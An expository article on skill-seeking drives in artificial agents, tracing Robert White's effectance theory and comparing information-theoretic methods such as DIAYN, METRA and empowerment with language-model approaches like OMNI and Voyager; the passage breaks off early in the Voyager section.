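# Skill-seeking in language-model agents such as Voyager and OMNI, compared with information-theoretic drives

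## What a drive toward competence is, and two ways to build one

Effectance is the psychologist Robert White's name for the motive to act on one's surroundings and become competent at dealing with them. White (1959) used it in *Motivation reconsidered* to explain why animals and children explore, handle and play with things without an obvious reward. Computer scientists have since tried to build something similar into artificial agents, so that they keep acquiring skills without a person setting each task. In one of the two main approaches, a formula scores the agent's behaviour and the agent learns to raise its score. In the other, a language model reads a description of what the agent can already do and judges which task is worth trying next.

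### What hunger-like drives could not explain

White was arguing against Clark Hull's drive theory, which *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) summarises. In Hull's theory, a bodily deficit, such as a lack of food or water, produces a drive. The drive energises behaviour, and any behaviour that reduces the deficit becomes more likely next time. Anything else an animal finds rewarding became so by regularly preceding food, water, sex or relief from pain, a process called secondary reinforcement.

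Laboratory animals repeatedly behaved in ways that this theory did not predict. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach one. The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* describes many similar experiments. Rats learned a brightness-discrimination problem when the only reward for a correct response was 60 seconds in a maze. In another experiment, a board held red and green screw eyes, and monkeys could remove only the red ones. Within a few sessions they were reaching for the red ones and seldom touching the green, though their only reward was a few seconds of handling. Mice with a fixed lever and a movable one in the cage overwhelmingly preferred the movable one. Monkeys worked at mechanical devices throughout ten-hour sessions. According to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, the psychologist Harry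 Harlow found that monkeys explored puzzles less of their own accord once he began to reward them for it.

Most psychologists rejected secondary reinforcement as an explanation for these cases, although it could in principle explain them if exploring had often led to food in the past. Barto gives two reasons for the rejection. Young animals explore too soon after birth to have learned this link. Also, a learned reward weakens unless the original reward sometimes follows it, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding even when no such reward follows.

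Some researchers responded by adding drives for manipulation, exploration and activity to Hull's list. White objected that these would not be drives in Hull's sense, because no tissue deficit prompts a monkey to pick up a puzzle. A meal ends hunger, but no particular act ends exploration, which tapers off. A drop in hunger also rewards an animal, whereas an exploring animal often seeks out novelty that arouses it further. If a drop in the exploratory drive amounts to boredom, Hull's principle implies that boredom is the reward for exploring, which is hard to believe.

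White instead grouped exploring, handling and playing under the heading of competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment, and called the motive behind them effectance. He thought drive theories were incomplete rather than wrong. Effectance motivates behavior during what he called "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis", when an animal is not hungry, thirsty or in danger. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find an earlier version of the idea in Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 about the pleasure of being a cause. On that view, hunger and thirst interrupt such activity more often than they start it.

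Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* calls competence "a fundamental human drive", but White himself came to resist the term. In a 1966 passage that Bergquist quotes in *I Dreamed I Was Flying*, he wrote that conceiving of the striving for competence as a drive "is apt to create confusion". In what follows, "drive" has its loose, everyday sense of a standing pressure toward some kind of activity.

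Effectance is distinctive in that it persists without outside reward and aims at effects. Durkin, Forster and Linton, in *The Sage Hill program for competency promotion*, reproduce White's description of how grasping, handling and letting go of objects develop. The behaviour is "directed, selective, and persistent", and it cannot serve hunger or any other primary drive until it is almost perfect. Effectance also moves on once a thing is mastered, though the evidence for this is less clear. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, point out that White's original usage required the effects to be novel, a condition that recent versions of the theory have dropped. Rats fit the original usage: they sniff and touch a new object, lose interest within minutes, and start again when the experimenter puts something else in the cage. Yet White also wrote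 in 1966 that the activity "subsides only with the gradual onset of fatigue". Both accounts can hold if novelty governs interest in each object and fatigue governs the activity as a whole.

*Stimulation Drives* interprets the animal experiments more modestly, proposing that animals seek stimulation and changes in it, and that any learning is a by-product. Mice, rats and monkeys in a dark cage will press a lever repeatedly just to turn on a light for a moment. This reading explains very well why monkeys held a door open for hours to watch other monkeys, since the watchers had no effect on what they saw. The screw eyes and the movable lever are better evidence for White's view, although moving an object also produces changes the animal can see and feel. The same ambiguity arises with machines, since an agent rewarded only for change may look as if it were seeking mastery.

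### Policies, rewards and skills

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward signal. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes given what it observes. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. The theory does not specify where the reward signal comes from. Barto regards this as an advantage, because a designer who wants something like curiosity can change only the source of the reward signal and keep the same learning method.

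Usually the number comes from a task that a person chose. A chess program, for example, might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own experience, for example from how unfamiliar a state is or how wrong a prediction was, rather than from success at a task set from outside. The boundary is not sharp. Barto, Singh and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, observe that an animal's brain produces all of its reward signals, including those that food triggers, so in one sense every reward is intrinsic. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter definition, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends primarily on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever the stimuli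 mean.

Lintunen and colleagues match effectance to a reward called RIDE (Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration), which Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel published in 2020. After each action the agent receives

R = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. The function φ turns a state into a list of numbers, and its training teaches it to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. N(s′) counts the agent's visits to the new state. The top of the fraction therefore measures the size of the effect, and the bottom shrinks the payment as the result becomes familiar. An action that changes φ by 2 units earns 2 the first time it leads to a given state, 1 the fourth time and 0.2 the hundredth.

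Having effects is only part of being competent. Lintunen and colleagues distinguish it from using a skill, performing well at an intended task, and increasing the strength or range of one's skills. RIDE rewards having effects but has no term for the other three. A skill here is a reusable way of acting, which a system may store as a policy, a program or a written note.

Barto and colleagues tried to make an agent accumulate skills in a simulated playroom. The room contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that made frightened sounds only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. Each skill consisted of a policy, a set of states in which it could start and a condition for stopping, and one skill could call on another. An agent that can already work the lights, the music and the bell has most of what it needs to set off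 the monkey. The intrinsic reward was a form of surprise, roughly 1 minus the agent's estimate of the probability that its current skill would produce the intended event at the next step. As the skill became reliable, the reward fell toward zero, which Barto and colleagues describe as the agent getting bored and moving on to learn something else.

In that design, the agent received a reward only for "salient" events, such as a bell ringing. As Lintunen and colleagues note, the designers hard-coded which events counted as salient, so this part of the design did not come from the formula.

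### Entropy and mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards use information theory to avoid such hand-made lists. The basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty about a variable. If a variable Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

and the unit is the bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) Suppose an agent has four skills and picks one at random, each with probability 1/4. The entropy of the choice is 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions.

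Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Let Z be the skill and S the place where the agent ends up. If the four skills end in four different places, the place identifies the skill, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If two of the skills end in the same place, the agent finishes there half the time, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains because either skill is equally likely. The other half of the time, the place still identifies the skill. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. A reward that grows with this quantity encourages the agent to end those two skills in different places. With four skills the mutual information cannot exceed 2 bits, so the reward stops growing once all four are distinguishable.

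Entropy can be high even when mutual information is zero. If every skill drops the agent in one of the four places at random, the entropy of the places is still 2 bits, but seeing the place now reveals nothing about the skill, so the mutual information is 0. This difference matters because some intrinsic rewards can leave an agent fixated on a source of random noise, as Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. Variety that the agent does not control adds nothing to mutual information. Mutual information is therefore closer than entropy to White's idea, since White's subject was effects that an animal produces itself.

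### A formula or a language model

The first design has the agent maximize an information-theoretic quantity. DIAYN, for example, rewards skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach, while empowerment scores a state by how much the agent's choices there could determine what happens next. People choose the formula but don't need to specify what any particular state or skill is for.

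In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that this generality is also the weakness. A large environment contains endless tasks that an agent could learn but no one would care about. Their example is an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. They invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty may produce results that differ on the surface but are trivial. A better formula might fix any given failure, but they doubt that a hand-written criterion for what is interesting will ever be satisfactory.

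Their proposal belongs to the second design, in which the judgement comes from a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of human writing to continue text. People write about what bores and interests them, so a model trained on that writing may be able to predict what they would find worth learning. Programs were built to assess interest before language models existed. Barto mentions AM, which Douglas Lenat built in 1976 and which guided its search with hand-written rules of thumb for "interestingness", whereas using a language model means nobody has to write such rules.

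A language model can set an agent's curriculum, which determines the task it tries next, and can also control the agent's actions. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives an observation of its environment, produces an action or a piece of code, and reads the result. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, uses a language model in both roles and stores its skills as code. OMNI uses one only to help choose tasks, while a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the actions.

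So the two designs overlap. OMNI keeps a numerical signal, learning progress, which tracks recent change in the agent's success rate on each task, and uses a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting to adjust the priorities set by that signal. This judgement affects which tasks the agent practises but not the reward that trains its policy, which is an ordinary +1 for completing the assigned task. Under the stricter definition of intrinsic motivation, the judgement would not count as intrinsic anyway, because it depends entirely on what the tasks mean.

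### Five questions for every system

Because the designs overlap, comparing systems on the same five questions is more useful than sorting them by label. The answers for the playroom agent are simple.

1. What receives the score? It may be a state, a skill, a finished attempt or the description of a task that no one has yet tried. In the playroom it was the agent's arrival at a salient event.
2. What does the scoring? The playroom agent used a subtraction, applied to a list of events that people had drawn up. In other systems it is a second neural network, a success rate, a language model or some mixture.
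3. What changes in the agent? Training altered the playroom agent's policies. An agent built on a language model can add a program to a library while the model's own parameters stay exactly as they were.
4. When does the pressure stop? A reward for surprise runs out when the agent can predict the event, and a reward for distinguishable skills levels off at its ceiling. A prompt that asks for something new has no such limit built into it, so any stopping point has to come from the model's answers, the environment or the budget.
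5. What would remove it? Deleting the surprise term would end the playroom agent's search for new skills but leave the old ones in place. Where the pressure comes from a sentence in a prompt, deleting the sentence might be enough, with no retraining at all; whether that counts against the agent's wanting anything depends on which theory of desire one accepts.

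## DIAYN and empowerment: scoring skills and states by mutual information

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is a method for training a simulated robot to perform many different skills without giving it a task. Its reward and an older measure called empowerment are both forms of mutual information between something the agent chooses and what happens afterwards. The two measures produce different behaviour, but neither formula has a term for how much an outcome matters.

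### Deriving DIAYN's reward

In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) use a single policy network with two inputs, the current state s and a skill number z. At the start of each episode, the program draws z at random from a fixed list and keeps it until the episode ends. At first the robot moves in much the same way whatever z is. A second network, the discriminator, guesses z from each state the robot reaches. Training improves these guesses and pushes the policy toward states where they are correct, so the numbers gradually come to stand for different behaviours.

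The discriminator receives states and not actions, because Eysenbach and colleagues did not want behaviors to count as different skills if an onlooker could not tell them apart. For example, a robot arm can grip a cup with more or less force, but the difference is not visible if the cup stays put.

Their objective has three terms. With S for the state, A for the action and Z for the skill, training maximises

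F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

I(S; Z) is large when the state reveals the skill. H(A | S) is the entropy of the robot's actions in a given state, pooled across all skills, so it is large when the skills together behave unpredictably. I(A; Z | S) measures how much the action reveals about the skill once the state is known. Subtracting it discourages skills that differ only in their actions.

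Writing out each mutual information as a difference of entropies gives

F = [H(Z) − H(Z | S)] + H(A | S) − [H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z)]

and H(A | S) cancels, leaving

F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the draw. It is greatest when all skills are equally likely, so Eysenbach and colleagues keep the draw uniform throughout training. They train the robot to reduce H(Z | S), the uncertainty about the skill that remains once the state is known, and to increase H(A | S, Z), the randomness of the robot's actions within a single skill.

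DIAYN rewards each skill for acting randomly because a skill can be both random and recognisable only if it keeps well away from the others. A robot acting randomly will stray, and if it strays into states that another skill also visits, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two skills. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the randomness term a weight of 0.1. In a test with a point moving around a box, a low weight produced skills that travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unvisited. A higher weight spread the skills over more of the box, and a still higher one made them hard to tell apart.

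One step remains, because nobody can compute the exact probability of each skill given each state in a large environment. The discriminator's estimate, q(z | s), takes its place. The resulting quantity can never exceed the true objective, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum, which statisticians call a variational lower bound. The learning algorithm handles the randomness term separately. What is left is the reward that the robot receives in each state:

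r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing skill z. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/4 and −log p(z) is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. The reward then depends only on how much probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill.

| Probability given to the correct skill | Reward (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
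| 0.99 | 1.38 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

Subtracting log p(z) adds the same 1.39 to the reward for every skill, but this constant still affects what the robot learns. Without it, the reward would be log q(z | s), which is never positive, so the robot would do best to end the episode as soon as possible. The one-legged hopper, for example, could do so by falling over. With the constant, the reward stays at or above zero as long as the discriminator does no worse than chance, which gives the robot a reason to keep going.

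The robot collects this reward over a whole episode, so two skills may pass through the same states on the way to different ones. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by starting an agent in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. All the skills look alike in the hallway and earn little reward there, but the agent learned to leave it because the skills could reach different states in the room.

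### What the simulated robots learned

The main tests used three standard simulated bodies, called the half cheetah, the hopper and the ant. The half cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves only forwards and backwards, learned to run in both directions at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop forwards and backwards, and dive. The four-legged ant, whose state consists of 111 numbers, learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line.

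Each robot body comes with a benchmark score, mostly for moving forward quickly. Eysenbach and colleagues did not train the robots on this score, but used it afterwards to measure how varied the skills were. Some hopper skills hopped or simply stood for a whole episode and scored at least 1,000, the bottom of the 1,000 to 3,000 range where algorithms trained directly on the score usually finish. Others hopped aggressively or dived backwards and scored between 100 and 1,000, and some fell over at once and scored less than 100. On the half cheetah, running in place, flopping onto the nose and backflipping all scored about −100, while running forward fast scored far more and running backward fast scored far less.

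The ant did worse. Its benchmark rewards survival and penalizes effort, so an untrained ant that does nothing scores close to 1,000. Although the ant learned many distinguishable skills, none scored higher than that, and running in different patterns generally lowered the score.

The skills were nevertheless useful as a starting point. When Eysenbach and colleagues continued training the best skill for each body on the benchmark score, all three bodies learned faster than they did from scratch. They also trained a controller that picked one of the frozen skills every few steps. It learned to take the cheetah over hurdles and the ant through five waypoints in order, and it outperformed several standard algorithms. The ant did better still when the researchers decided that its skills should differ in where it went, and gave the discriminator only the position of its centre of mass.

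Fixing the probability p(z) of drawing each skill also matters. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learns these probabilities. Skills that are already distinctive are then drawn more often, get more practice and become more distinctive, while the others get less practice. Eysenbach and colleagues measured this with the effective number of skills, e^H(Z), which is 50 when an agent draws 50 skills equally often. Learning the probabilities cut this number to about a tenth.

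### Why the pressure runs out

With n skills, the mutual information cannot exceed log n, which gives the ceiling of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, for four skills. The ceiling is 3.91 nats for 50 skills and 6.91 for 1,000, and doubling the number of skills raises it by only 0.69. The reward also levels off as the discriminator improves. With four skills, raising the discriminator's certainty from chance to 90% adds 1.28 nats per step to the robot's reward, but raising it from 90% to 99% adds less than 0.1 more.

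At the ceiling, a DIAYN agent keeps receiving its highest reward for repeating skills it has already mastered, whereas the playroom agent's reward disappeared. It no longer has any incentive to change, apart from the pressure of the randomness term. In a run with 20 half-cheetah skills, that term levelled off early in training, while the skills were still becoming easier to distinguish. The agent also cannot add a 51st skill to a list of 50. DIAYN is therefore a poor match for the side of effectance that White tied to novelty.

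A high score also says little about how different the skills are. Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures*, illustrate this with two sets of four skills in a grid maze. In one set, each skill occupies a single cell, so the set covers four cells. In the other, each skill divides its time equally between two cells of its own, so the set covers eight. Mutual information is the same whichever variable one starts from, so it also equals H(S) − H(S | Z), the uncertainty about the cell minus what remains once the skill is known:

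- Four cells: log 4 − 0 = log 4
- Eight cells: log 8 − log 2 = log 4

The wider set of skills has more entropy over cells, but the cell each skill reaches is harder to predict by the same amount. Both sets therefore get the maximum score, although the wider one covers twice as much of the maze.

Distance doesn't affect the score either. Four skills that stop in four neighbouring cells score as well as four that reach the far corners. A robot with precise joint sensors could in principle get the maximum score with fifty skills that each stand still in a slightly different pose. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised the problem and included the randomness term partly to counter it. Le Tolguenec and colleagues instead direct each skill toward states that earlier versions of the policy rarely visited and that the other current skills seldom reach. Their objective is no longer a lower bound on mutual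 information, which they accept in exchange for better exploration.

### METRA pays for distance

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) reported in *METRA* that methods based on mutual information often learn simple, static behaviours, and they attributed this to the formula. Mutual information compares how often each skill and state occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. This comparison doesn't depend on where the states are, so stretching the maze to a hundred times its size would leave the score unchanged.

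Park and colleagues replaced that comparison with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Skills that end up far apart therefore score higher than skills that end up close together. They measured how far apart two states are by temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps an agent needs to get from one to the other, because physical distance means little when the robot's observations are camera images.

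In the version they trained, a network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, which one can think of as a position on a map. The constraint is that states one step apart in the environment lie at most 1 unit apart on the map. A skill z is now a direction on the map, and the reward for going from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

which is how far the robot moved in the direction of z. If z points east, a step that moves the robot 0.8 units east and 0.3 north earns 0.8, and a step 0.8 units west earns −0.8. Over an episode the intermediate positions cancel, so the total depends only on where the robot started and finished. Rocking back and forth for 200 steps earns roughly nothing, while steady progress for 200 steps can earn up to 200. There is still a ceiling, but it depends on how far the robot can get in the time available.

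The map has only a few dimensions (two for the ant), so training uses them to represent whatever takes longest to traverse. For a walking robot, that is its location rather than its leg angles. Park and colleagues compare the effect to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most.

The METRA paper tested its method against 11 earlier ones on five simulated robots. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot or a humanoid around in varied ways from 64-by-64-pixel images, though it needed a coloured floor so that the robot could work out its location. DIAYN explored little of the space, as did methods that reward novelty alone. Those methods mostly produced chaotic movement, because a robot with many joints can keep finding new poses without going anywhere.

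Temporal distance is still a choice about what counts as a big difference, even though it doesn't require anyone to list interesting events. METRA's map makes the distance between two states the same in both directions, so it can be at most the number of steps in the quicker direction. If knocking a glass off a table and breaking it takes one step, the map can place the intact and broken states at most 1 unit apart, even though no number of steps would repair the glass. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the map may be too restrictive in environments where many changes are hard to reverse.

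### Was mutual information to blame?

METRA's success seemed to show that mutual information was the wrong thing to maximise. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, disagreed. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They began with a standard lower bound on the mutual information between a skill and a step from s to s′. Writing Δ for the movement φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is the average of

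Δ · z − log E[exp(Δ · z′)]

where E is an average over skills z′ drawn at random. The expression Δ · z measures how well the movement matches the skill in force. The logarithm measures how well the same movement would match other skills, and subtracting it penalises movements that do not single out one skill.

Zheng and colleagues showed that METRA's method for training the map φ is approximately the same as maximising this bound. The theory requires METRA's constraint on the map to hold for every step, but in practice it holds only on average. In a long run with the ant, the average squared step length settled at 0.988, but many individual steps were longer than 1. This average constraint has nearly the same effect as the logarithm. When Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's training objective for the map with the mutual information bound, the ant explored just as well.

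METRA trains the policy differently, because its reward keeps Δ · z and leaves out the logarithm. The logarithm grows with the length of the movement, so in a pure mutual information reward it cancels most of the gain from moving further. Zheng and colleagues call it an "anti-exploration term". They prove that the reward without it is a lower bound on a different quantity, known as an information bottleneck:

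I(S, S′; Z) − I(S, S′; Δ)

This is the information that a step carries about the skill, minus the information it carries about the movement on the map.

They then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains the map with the mutual information bound and the policy with METRA's reward. CSF performed about as well as METRA overall across six simulated tasks, though it explored much better with a robot arm that moves objects and somewhat worse with the four-legged robot. When they put the logarithm back into the policy's reward, so that the agent maximised mutual information alone, CSF failed to discover skills.

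The two papers therefore agree more than their framing suggests. Zheng and colleagues make a good case that the Wasserstein distance isn't needed to explain why METRA works, and that mutual information is a sound way to train the map. But in their own experiment, plain mutual information did not work as the reward for the policy, which supports Park and colleagues on the point that matters most here.

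Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, offer a third explanation, that the objective is sound but the estimate of it is inaccurate. The discriminator in DIAYN learns from the states that the current policy visits. If a small change to the policy would lead to new states, the discriminator has not been trained on them and may predict poorly there. The estimated mutual information then falls even if the true value has risen, and training discourages the change. Levy and colleagues give their discriminator the policy's parameters as an input, so that it can make predictions specific to each candidate policy. They report that their method learns significantly more skills than leading methods.

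Their argument also suggests that the number of skills, n, which sets the log n ceiling, affects how far the skills spread out. Suppose a robot's movements are slightly random, so that it cannot stop at an exact point. Two skills aimed at almost the same spot can then be confused. A robot with four skills can still keep them distinct in one corner of the room, but a robot with thousands has to use the whole floor. On this view, DIAYN's agents could keep their skills close together partly because they had so few to tell apart. Adding skills would spread them out only because of noise, however, and noise has no particular connection with which differences between skills are worth having.

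### Empowerment as channel capacity

Eysenbach and colleagues note that one can read DIAYN's objective as the empowerment of an agent whose "actions" are whole skills. The original definition of empowerment, from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005), is simpler. They wanted a general measure of how good a situation is that would apply to any animal or robot without anyone specifying a goal. Their idea was that, other things being equal, it is better to have more options. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, where players improved when they discovered the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

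Counting actions is not enough, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the body and its surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions and "receives" whatever its sensors register n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could achieve:

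E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions of action sequences. It does not depend on what the agent usually does. An agent that always sits still has the same empowerment as a restless one in the same place with the same body.

When every action has a fixed result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Take an agent on a grid that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In the open it can reach 5 cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only 3, which gives 1.58 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 cells in the open (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). An agent locked in a single cell has zero empowerment.

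Only effects that the agent can perceive count toward its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The effects don't have to be useful. By this measure, an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash of light has a reason to keep both its eyes and the flash, even if the flash serves no purpose.

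### Being in control and exerting control

An agent can maximise empowerment by going where it has many options or by using the options it has. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give each its own name, following a distinction that Philippe Capdepuy drew in 2011. Potential empowerment is the most information that an agent's choices could carry about its future state from where it stands. Effective empowerment is the information that the choices of a particular set of skills actually do carry. Their definitions use skills that respond to the situation as it unfolds, in place of fixed sequences of actions, and look at the state at a random future time. For a starting state s,

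effective empowerment = I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s), for the skills the agent has

potential empowerment = the maximum of this quantity over all possible sets of skills

where S₀ is the starting state and S₊ the future one.

Their example is a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, because the robot has the most ways down from the summit, even though it never needs to take any of them. With a set of skills that has high effective empowerment, the robot starts at the summit and descends by a different route for each skill, so its later position shows which skill it used. They describe the robot that stays on the summit as "being in control" and the robot that descends as "actively exerting control".

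DIAYN and most later methods of this family maximise effective empowerment, even where their designers describe them in terms of empowerment generally. The two quantities differ in how close they come to White's idea. A rat that handles a new object is producing effects, so it is more like an agent descending from the summit than one that stays there, keeping its options open without practising anything.

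One reason for the emphasis on effective empowerment is that potential empowerment is hard to compute. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) explain in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* that an agent has to search for the best possible set of skills in each of many states, and that each search may involve trying out thousands of candidate sets many times. Earlier methods avoided this by assuming a simulator of the environment. Levy and colleagues replace the simulator with a simpler model that predicts a compressed summary of the outcome, and they obtained sets of skills similar in size to those from the earlier methods. They did not reward an agent for moving to states where it would have more skills. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in complex, continuous environments, and their experiments use small grids.

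Making all skills equally likely, as DIAYN does, can also leave an agent slightly below capacity. Suppose an agent has two skills, one that always leads to state B and one that leads to A half the time and to B the other half. Ji and colleagues show that the agent sends the most information by using the unreliable skill only 40% of the time. This gives about 0.322 bits, compared with 0.311 for an even split. With a continuous range of skills, such as METRA's directions, an even spread loses nothing, because a policy can assign a larger share of the range to the behaviour it needs more often. Even in the two-skill example, the loss is tiny compared with what happened when DIAYN learned the probabilities and lost nine-tenths of its skills.

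### Empowered states are central

Researchers had long suspected that states with high empowerment are in some sense central, and Ji and colleagues proved it in October 2026. From a given starting state, each possible policy produces a certain distribution of future states. Imagine these distributions as points in a space, and look for the single distribution q that lies as close as possible to the most distant of them. The theorem is that potential empowerment equals this smallest possible greatest distance:

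potential empowerment = min over q of max over p of D(p ‖ q)

Here p is any distribution that the agent can bring about, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Potential empowerment is the radius of the agent's possible futures. If an agent can reliably reach any of four places, the best q gives each place a probability of 1/4. Each of the four futures is then at a distance of log 4 from q, so the agent's empowerment is log 4.

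In one grid, an agent needed a key from the top of a hallway to enter certain areas. The policy that maximised potential empowerment first fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room. Having the key made the agent's state more central because the agent could then reach more futures, so a central state need not be at the physical centre.

Suppose an agent repeatedly starts from the same state and follows a skill for a while, trying to reach a particular destination. Ji and colleagues also prove that empowerment equals the average reduction in the logarithm of the number of attempts the agent needs if it always uses the right skill instead of picking one at random each time. With four reliable exits, random picking takes four attempts on average and the right skill takes one, a reduction of log 4. Doorways between rooms score highly because going left or right from a doorway quickly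 leads to very different places. When empowerment was computed over a long enough horizon, moving the door from the centre of the wall to the corner moved the most empowered cells in their grids with it.

### When empowerment helps with later tasks

Being central would be valuable if it prepared an agent for tasks it has not yet received. In 2014 Christoph Salge and colleagues proposed that empowerment provides such a motivation, useful for a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this claim for environments with finitely many states.

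In their setup, an agent first learns its skills without any task. Someone then assigns a reward to every state at random, and the agent picks whichever skill earns the most. The rewards are spread evenly, in the sense that they have an average of zero and no state is likelier than another to be valuable. Let J be the reward that the agent obtains on average by choosing the best skill. Then

J ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

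so the benefit is at least about half the mutual information in nats. For four skills that lead reliably to four different states, the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.69. The true value in that case is about 2.06, since the agent gets the largest of four random rewards. For fifty such skills the guarantee is about 1.9 and the true value about 15.9. Ji and colleagues observed the same pattern in their tests: the guarantee is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes, and grows looser as the number of outcomes increases.

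The theorem gives only a minimum, so it does not imply that a more empowered state is always a better place to wait for a task. Ji and colleagues construct a case where one state gives reliable access to two outcomes and another gives less reliable access to three. The state with two outcomes has higher empowerment, but an agent does better on later tasks if it starts from the state with three.

The guarantee fails altogether in continuous spaces. Suppose a robot has many skills, each of which takes it to its own exact point inside a circle one millimetre across. If its sensors are perfect, every end point identifies a skill, and the mutual information grows without limit as the number of skills increases. But if the reward changes by no more than 1 unit per metre, any two skills differ in value by at most 0.001, so the choice between them hardly affects the reward. Ji and colleagues prove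 that such environments exist for any number of skills and any size of circle. Their theorem formalises the weakness that Park and colleagues identified in DIAYN, which is that perfectly distinguishable skills can lead to practically the same outcome.

It also fails when some outcomes matter more than others, even if the number of states is finite. Ji and colleagues show that an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment while its skills are of almost no help with the tasks it will face. For example, the agent that Zhang and colleagues warned about, which endlessly rearranges silverware, could have high empowerment and still be of almost no help if every task its owner might set concerned the stove.

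This result is the more damaging of the two in practice, because the tasks people care about are rarely spread evenly over everything an agent could do. Finer sensors or a better estimate of the mutual information would not help. Ji and colleagues point out that, without outside information, the formula can score one state above another only because the agent has more control there.

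## Voyager: a prompt that asks for new things and a library of code

Voyager plays Minecraft, a game with no set goal in which players explore a landscape made of blocks, dig up materials and turn them into tools. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 choose each task, write the code that controls the character and judge whether the attempt had worked. GPT-4 had learned a lot about Minecraft from its training text, so it could use information about which outcomes players care about. An empowerment formula lacks that information.

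### One cycle, from prompt to stored program

Voyager starts each cycle by prompting GPT-4 for the next task. The prompt is in the first person, as if a player were asking a mentor for advice. The player's stated goal is to "discover as many diverse things as possible" and to become the world's best at the game. The prompt then describes the character's situation, including its inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, and the tasks it has completed or failed.

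The prompt also requires the next task to be "novel and interesting" but not too hard. GPT-4 must not suggest digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to keep exploring. It also must not suggest building, planting or trading, because Voyager cannot see the screen and cannot reliably check the results.

The prompt grows as the character gains experience. At first it leaves out most of the inventory, and it includes health and hunger only after 15 completed tasks. From that point, Voyager also uses GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, to generate and answer questions about the game, such as which ores a sparse jungle contains, and adds the answers to the prompt.

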